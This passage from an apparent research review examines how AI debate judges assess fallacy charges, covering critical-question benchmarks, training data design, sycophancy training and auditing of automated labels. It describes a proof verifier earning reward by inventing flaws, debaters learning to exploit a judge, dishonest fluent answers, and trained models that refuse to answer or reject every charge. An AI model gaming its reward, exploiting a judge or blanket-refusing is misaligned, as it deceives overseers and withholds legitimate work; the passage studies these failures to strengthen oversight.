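Calvo Figueras and Agerri then had 11 models write three questions about each of 34 test passages. To score a new question, they looked for one in their collection that asked for the same information, and gave the new question the same label. A question with no match counted as not useful, which probably made the scores somewhat too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 57 per cent useful questions across three ways of finding matches, and the weakest model scored 42 per cent.

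Some models relied heavily on templates. About half of the questions from two Qwen models asked either how the speaker addressed a related issue or what evidence the speaker gave for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also often asked for evidence, but was better at choosing which claim to ask about. A stock question can therefore be good if it targets a weak point.

Models did much worse when Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave them the labelling rules and asked them to label questions themselves. No model's agreement score with people was above 0.1, even after the researchers tried simpler instructions, examples and extra training. This is worrying for debate, since a judge has to decide whether Bob's question deserves an answer. The labelling models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small open models, all now old, so current models may do much better.

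Systems in a competition based on the same data showed a similar weakness. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning team's system, in which one model wrote eight questions about a passage and another chose three. The team submitted three versions using different models. Automatic scoring rated between 36.3 and 50.0 per cent of their questions useful, but could not find a match for roughly a third. After people labelled the unmatched questions, the best version scored 67.6 per cent.

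In tests on other passages, Favero and colleagues found that 55.9 per cent of questions were useful when chosen at random, 59.3 per cent when chosen by the selecting model, and 93.5 per cent when chosen perfectly using the labels. The eight questions nearly always included enough useful ones, so for these older models, recognising a useful question seems to have been a bigger problem than writing one.

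### Questions that cast doubt on everything

A judge who has a list of critical questions might start to see every argument as doubtful. The benchmark data contains about 14 useful questions per passage, although the passages average only 738 characters. If real arguments typically leave that much to ask about, finding a good question is little evidence that an argument is fallacious.

There is little evidence on whether critical questions make judges too suspicious. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning made models more likely to object to sound sentences, but they did not test critical questions. Every letter in the experiment by Song and colleagues was fallacious, so it could not show whether pupils would wrongly condemn a sound one. If anything, the pupils were often too trusting. Many liked the idea of cash for grades, and Song and colleagues suspect that this led them to agree with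 the letter instead of criticising it.

How a judge uses critical questions could make a large difference to the judge's accuracy. Suppose an argument from an expert faces six questions, and the judge wrongly finds fault with a good answer 10 per cent of the time and correctly finds fault with a bad one 80 per cent of the time. If the judge asks all six and rejects the argument for any fault, the judge will reject about 47 per cent of sound arguments (1 − 0.9⁶) and 88 per cent of arguments with one bad answer.

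Now suppose the judge considers only the question that Bob says the argument fails. The judge rejects 10 per cent of sound arguments, and 80 per cent of bad ones if Bob has named the right question. The gap between the two rates grows from 41 to 70 percentage points, so being right helps a debater much more. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the judge's mistakes as independent, but they show why a judge shouldn't work through a whole list looking for something wrong.

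The drawback is that the judge will miss flaws Bob never mentions. That is more acceptable in a debate than elsewhere, because finding flaws is Bob's job.

### Answers that sound good

Even when Bob asks the right question, Alice may satisfy the judge with a fluent but false answer. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) show how well current models can answer critical questions when nobody checks whether the answers are true. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed solution and asked what should be done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argumentation scheme in each reply and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The model that had given the reply then had to answer them.

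Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers on whether the claims were reasonable to believe, whether they were relevant, and whether together they gave enough reason for the conclusion. They also scored the defence as a whole. A defence failed if it received the lowest mark on any of these measures.

Only 18.2 per cent of the scored defences failed, and two models produced about two thirds of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6's defences failed 54.8 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3's failed 50.6 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. Hardly any answers failed for irrelevance. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, but judges who each failed 18.2 per cent of defences at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time.

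Henselmans and colleagues chose to measure how well a model could defend its position, regardless of what the position was. This makes sense for moral dilemmas, where nobody has an answer key. In a factual debate, though, Alice can give a relevant, well-organised defence of a false claim. Such a defence could realistically mislead a judge, since Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations made model judges less likely to reject wrong answers.

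The failures point to another danger. Weak and strong defences were about the same length, but the weak ones used words such as "might" and "could" about 50 per cent more often. The models rarely contradicted themselves, and more often qualified a claim after someone questioned it. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish justified qualifications from unjustified ones.

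In the filter debate, Bob might ask whether the two districts differ in some way that could explain the fall in illness. An honest Alice might say, "They may differ in age, but probably not by enough to explain the whole fall." A dishonest Alice might say, "No, the districts are identical." A judge who marks down every qualification could prefer the second answer, although the first is more likely to be true.

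A model that asks good questions may still give way when someone argues back. In 1,000 simulated lessons, Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o to convince a learner, played by another copy of GPT-4o, that a passage was fallacious. The tutor held its position in only 8.7 per cent of lessons. When they warned it about common tutoring mistakes, including giving way, the figure rose to 48.1 per cent. With LFTutor's four steps, it was 87.9 per cent.

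Part of this improvement seems to come from handling one issue at a time. In a smaller test, the figure fell to 61 per cent when LFTutor could use several kinds of response in a turn, and to 78 per cent without the list of disputed points. A debate judge could keep a similar list and settle one question before moving to the next. This should make the judge harder to distract, but it is only useful if the judge still accepts good answers.

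The judge's best protection against a fluent answer is to hold Alice to the same standard of evidence as Bob. If she says both districts have the same proportion of small children, she should have to point to the figures. The judge can also catch some bad answers from the transcript alone. In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, all 144 defences that the judges marked as contradictory or abandoned also failed for not answering the questions adequately.

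Unlike this study, a debate includes an opponent who has a reason to expose false answers. The models in the study answered a fixed set of questions and nobody disputed their answers, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent may make fluent falsehoods less effective, but Bob can also raise fluent false objections.

### Questions that belong to the wrong scheme

A judge who misidentifies an argument's scheme will ask the wrong questions. Suppose Alice says, "Dr Mensah compared the two districts and found that illness fell only where the filter was on." If the judge treats this as an argument from expert opinion, they will naturally ask about Mensah's field and honesty. Mensah may do well on both even though the comparison is poor. The judge would then miss the more important question of whether something else about the districts could explain the fall in illness.

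Early programs were bad at identifying schemes. Calvo Figueras and Agerri cite a 2021 experiment in which BERT, a small language model from 2018, chose among seven categories and was right 27.5 per cent of the time. Modern models are far more capable, but Henselmans and colleagues provide little evidence of how accurately Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned schemes, because they did not have a second model check its assignments.

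Henselmans and colleagues did find that a model's justification used a different scheme from the reasoning before it in about 20 to 42 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. They think that models recast their reasoning into a form that is easier to defend to a reader, for instance by talking about consequences instead of values. Some of the apparent changes may instead come from inconsistent labelling, since each text could fit more than one scheme.

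Relying only on schemes can make the questions worse, even when the schemes are correctly identified. Favero and colleagues used passages that people had already labelled with their schemes, and had a model select from questions written in four ways.

| How the model wrote the questions | Useful questions after selection (%) |
|---|---|
| Without schemes | 57.7 |
| With all the passage's schemes at once | 56.5 |
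| With each scheme separately | 51.6 |
| Some with schemes and some without | 62.4 |

The mixed method worked best, and 81 per cent of the questions the model selected with that method came from the instructions that included schemes. Schemes apparently gave the model useful ideas, as long as it could also ask about things they left out. However, automatic matching left about a quarter to a third of the questions unscored, so the differences of a few points are uncertain.

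A debate judge can most safely use a scheme as a source of questions they might otherwise overlook. The scheme shouldn't limit what Bob can ask. If he asks whether the district without the filter had fewer small children, the judge can see why this matters to Mensah's comparison, even after mistaking the comparison for a simple appeal to authority.

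## Training a judge to assess fallacy charges

Developers could also use labelled examples to train a model to assess fallacy charges. None of the studies below did this for a debate. They trained models to stand by correct answers, detect fallacies, notice bias or check proofs, and their results suggest which examples a judge would need.

### What the examples would have to contain

The examples should include sound and fallacious arguments that use the same scheme, so that the judge can't treat the scheme itself as the flaw. Each argument should appear without a charge, with a bare label, and with a reasoned charge. In the filter debate, that gives six combinations.

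| Bob's charge | Alice mentions only the timing | Alice also mentions the other district |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fallacious argument | Sound argument |
| "Post hoc fallacy." | Real flaw, which Bob leaves unexplained | False label |
| "Illness may have fallen everywhere that season, and Alice hasn't ruled that out." | Legitimate charge | Misused charge |

Bob's words are the same in both columns, so the judge has to read Alice's argument to tell the true charge from the false one.

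The judge should rule separately on the argument and on the charge, because Bob can call a flawed argument fallacious without knowing what is wrong with it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a contradiction, that a verifier with limited time can check. The judge could require the same of a fallacy charge. Bob would then get no credit for a bare label, even when Alice's argument is fallacious. The designer would still have to decide how to combine the two rulings into a verdict.

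Jargon needs to vary separately. A judge should give the same ruling on "Alice hasn't ruled out a change of season" and "Seasonal confounding remains uncontrolled", because they are the same charge in different words. Including a plain and a technical version of each charge raises the number of combinations from six to ten.

Some charges against fallacious arguments should also name the wrong defect. For example, if Alice mentions only the timing and Bob accuses her of misquoting him, her argument is fallacious, but his charge is still unsound. Without such cases, the judge could rule on every reasoned charge by assessing Alice's argument and ignoring what Bob said about it.

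People would have to check the labels, since writers don't always produce what they intend. Singh and colleagues note that when Yeh and colleagues collected comments for CoCoLoFa, experts judged 12 of 237 to be "fallacy-like but valid".

### What a judge learns when examples are missing

If the charges in the training data were all true, or all false, the judge could learn to give that same verdict on every charge without checking the argument. Smaller gaps in the data would allow narrower shortcuts, such as accepting every charge of circular reasoning because the data contained no false ones.

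| Missing examples | Shortcut the judge could learn |
|---|---|
| Fallacious arguments without a charge | If nobody objects, the argument is sound. |
| Sound arguments without a charge | If nobody objects, the argument is fallacious. |
| Sound arguments with a bare label | A named fallacy is a real one. |
| Fallacious arguments with a bare label | A label without a reason means the argument is sound. |
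| Sound arguments with a reasoned charge | A charge with a reason is true. |
| Fallacious arguments with a reasoned charge | A charge with a reason is false. |
| False charges in technical language | Jargon means expertise. |
| True charges in technical language | Jargon means a bluff. |

Models do learn such shortcuts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on examples in which users' answers to arithmetic problems were always right. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports the opposite mistake in models trained against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. These models accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of users' correct answers.

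Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared one-sided and balanced training. They used dialogues in which two language models argued about trivia questions to train models to resist bad persuasion, accept good persuasion, or do both. In half of the test cases, another speaker tried to talk the model out of a right answer, and in the other half the speaker corrected a wrong one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

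| Training | Kept the right answer (%) | Accepted the correction (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training this model only to resist didn't help it keep right answers, perhaps because some versions learned to refuse to answer. The same training did help the smaller Mistral 7B keep right answers, raising its score from 25.3 to 64.7 per cent, but its acceptance of corrections fell from 65.6 to 22.4 per cent. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training data with equal numbers of right and wrong user opinions, so that the model doesn't learn to always disagree.

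A judge can still learn the wrong rule from balanced data. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96 per cent of one trained model's decisions to switch or keep its answer almost entirely from how probable the model found the two answers. Deciding this way works well for trivia, but a judge that did so would accept fallacy charges against conclusions it already doubted. Its training data should therefore include bad arguments for true conclusions and reasonable arguments for false ones.

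### Telling a better judge from a stricter one

The two basic measures of a judge are the share of legitimate charges it accepts and the share of misused charges it accepts. Suppose debaters make 100 charges, 30 of them legitimate. The judge accepts 27 of the legitimate charges (90 per cent) and about 41 of the 70 misused ones (59 per cent). Only 27 of the 68 accepted charges, or about 40 per cent, are legitimate.

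These rates are illustrative. The 59 per cent is the share of matched valid arguments that Singh and colleagues' trained classifier flagged when nobody had made a charge. The other two figures are invented.

The table compares this judge with three others facing the same 100 charges.

| Judge | Legitimate charges accepted (%) | Misused charges accepted (%) | Gap (points) | Accepted charges that are right (%) | Correct rulings out of 100 |
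|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 59 | 31 | 40 | 56 |
| Stricter | 60 | 29 | 31 | 47 | 68 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | None accepted | 70 |
| More discriminating | 90 | 29 | 61 | 57 | 77 |

The stricter judge makes more correct rulings than the original and is right more often when it accepts a charge. But it is no better at telling legitimate charges from false ones, and it rejects 12 legitimate charges instead of 3. A judge that rejects every charge makes even more correct rulings, because most of the charges are false. Developers who trained for overall accuracy could therefore end up with a judge that rejects every charge Bob makes.

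The share of accepted charges that are legitimate also depends on how often debaters make legitimate charges. If only 10 of the 100 charges were legitimate, fewer than 15 per cent of those the original judge accepted would be legitimate, even though the judge hadn't changed. The gap between the acceptance rates for legitimate and misused charges doesn't depend on this mix, but it can shift when a judge's threshold for accepting a charge changes. To compare judges more fairly, researchers could have each one estimate the probability that a charge is legitimate. They could then set the thresholds so that every judge accepts, say, 20 per cent of misused charges, and see which accepts the most legitimate ones.

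In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) show how easily training makes a model strict instead of discerning. They tested four small models in two situations. In one, which resembles a fallacy charge made without an argument, a user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason, and the model should have kept its right answer. In the other, which resembles a reasoned charge, someone supplied relevant evidence, and the model should have corrected its wrong answer.

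Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure made it give up right answers on a fact-checking dataset 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also corrected wrong answers 48.9 to 53.7 points less often, depending on who seemed to be offering the evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence largely solved the problem on that dataset. The model still gave up right answers 26.4 points less often than before training, and it corrected wrong ones 0.9 to 9.7 points more often.

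Yet joint training failed to improve both skills at once in 7 of 16 cases across four models and four datasets. Ma and colleagues found that the parts of the models involved in yielding to pressure overlapped substantially with those involved in accepting evidence, which may be why the two are hard to separate. Including every kind of example in the training data is necessary but may not be enough.

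### Training on edited pairs

Counterfactual augmentation produces closely matched training examples. An editor changes an example just enough to reverse its correct label, and the model trains on both versions. Adding the comparison with the other district to Alice's weak argument would make such a pair. Most of the wording appears in both versions, so the model can't use it to predict the label.

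Researchers developed the method for datasets in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), models that saw only the second sentence had scored as much as 35 points above chance, so in 2020 Kaushik and colleagues paid people to edit the examples. The paper found that models trained on the edited data did not generalise better than models trained on ordinary data. Editing also takes one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

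Data on fallacy charges could have the same fault as those early datasets. To find out, developers could train a model on Bob's charges without Alice's arguments. If the model could predict which charges were legitimate, the wording of the charges would contain clues to the answer.

Navyansh Singh applied counterfactual augmentation to fallacies in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2026). Singh and colleagues later wrote that this work used small edits to build sound counterparts to fallacies and found a real and persistent bias in fallacy detection, but did not use argumentation schemes to decide what to edit. They say it is still unknown whether training on equal numbers of examples from each scheme would make detectors less likely to flag sound arguments. The evidence that detectors are biased is therefore much stronger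 than the evidence that training on edited pairs corrects the bias.

It seems sensible to train a judge on both edited pairs and arguments written from scratch. Edited pairs draw the judge's attention to the detail that matters, and the new arguments show whether the judge can find that detail in unfamiliar wording.

### Training a model to check alleged flaws

The closest example of training a model to check accusations comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to read a proof, list its flaws, and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier earned a higher reward the closer its score was to an expert's.

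This reward had a loophole. If a proof was flawed, the verifier could invent a different flaw, give the right score and still receive full reward. A debate judge could do the same by rejecting Alice's fallacious argument for a reason unrelated to the fallacy.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which they trained to predict experts' ratings of the verifier's lists of flaws. The meta-verifier checks whether each alleged flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of three numbers: one for following the required format, one for the accuracy of its score, and the meta-verifier's rating. The verifier could now lose its whole reward for inventing a flaw, even if its score was right.

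The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the improvement could be judge hacking.

Shao and colleagues observed that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check. This is encouraging for debate, where Bob finds the flaw and the judge only checks it. But it is usually clearer whether a step in a proof is valid than whether two districts are similar enough to compare.

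### Prompting and question forms

Training may be unnecessary if better instructions work as well. Yin and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction on three models and seven biases, with 500 cases for each bias. One warned the judge about a bias before it gave a verdict. The other had the judge review its verdict for that bias and then decide again. The study compared both with a separate critic that other researchers had trained to detect four of the biases.

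The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer when the wrong one came with fabricated citations and scholarly wording.

| Judge | Standard instructions (%) | Warning (%) | Own review (%) | Trained critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Reviewing its own verdict helped the judge in 20 of 21 cases across all seven biases. The trained critic helped with fake citations, although its training had not included them. But across the three biases that were new to it, the critic made the judges worse in 5 of 9 cases, by up to 2.6 percentage points. It also made all three judges less consistent when the two answers swapped places, although its training had covered that bias.

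The fabricated citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored 100 per cent. The test therefore can't show whether the warning made judges more discerning or just more suspicious of citations. Adding right answers with genuine citations would help distinguish these effects.

The warning probably worked better than the review because the review had the judge look for bias in its own verdict instead of flaws in the argument. Of the 106 verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong under standard instructions, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. In one review, the model recognised that a cited paper on vaccines was fraudulent, but decided that its verdict was unbiased because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly. A judge reviewing a fallacy charge should therefore check whether Alice's argument has the alleged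 defect, not whether its own earlier ruling was biased.

A fixed question form goes further by making the judge write answers before ruling. It could have a space for each of the five steps for testing a charge. Liu and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding, but haven't tested it. They note that checklists have made courtroom judges' decisions more uniform, but uniform decisions can still be wrong.

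A form might also help simply by making the judge write more. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the effect of a challenge on a model depends on how much the model is allowed to write before answering. When the model had room to reason, even a challenge that contained no information could help it correct its mistakes. Any comparison of a form, a warning and training should therefore let the judge write the same amount in each case.

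Instructions and forms seem a better place to start than training. Developers can change them as soon as they discover a new trick, and human judges can use the same form. Training makes more sense if a judge with good instructions still can't tell legitimate charges from misused ones. The two also combine well, since developers could reward a model for filling in the form correctly as well as for its ruling.

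### When debaters adapt to the judge

The main objection to training a judge is that debaters will learn to beat it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, with enough training, even a relatively weak model can learn to exploit a stronger judge. If a judge learned to reject fallacy labels that come without reasons, debaters might learn to attach a plausible but irrelevant reason to every label.

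Judges can also become outdated even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to choose between right and wrong answers to difficult mathematics problems. They trained some judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, and others on answers from stronger models, which solved 42 to 50 per cent.

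Judges trained on the weaker models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Some of that drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same test, so up-to-date training data helps. Judges also usually did worse on problems that weren't in their training data, by as much as 10.2 points. A judge trained on debates about public health might therefore need new examples before it could assess fallacy charges in debates about economics.

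Developers can respond by regularly adding charges from recent debates to the training data. They may not need to train a new judge each time. For two of the three judges that Singh, Xu and colleagues tested, further training on newer answers worked about as well on those answers as training from scratch. Older examples should stay in the tests so that developers notice if an old trick starts to mislead the judge again.

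The new charges need labels, and Shao and colleagues automated much of this work. They had the verifier analyse each proof several times, then they checked every alleged flaw several times. If enough of the harshest analyses held up, the proof received the low score those analyses gave. If no check confirmed any flaw, it received full marks. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. By the last two rounds of training, the automated process had replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

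In a debate, this process could make a shared blind spot worse. If a new kind of false charge fooled every copy of the judge, it would enter the training data as legitimate. People should therefore audit a random sample of rulings, including those on which all the copies agree. If a trick accounts for 5 per cent of accepted charges, a random sample of 60 accepted charges has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one instance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). People also need to sample rejected charges, because the judge may be rejecting legitimate ones.

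The auditors also have to recognise the trick, which few of the human judges in the detective debates could do. They would therefore need access to the original evidence, knowledge of the subject, and more time than those judges had. Developers should keep some audited cases out of the training data so that they can test whether the judge spots the trick in cases it hasn't trained on.
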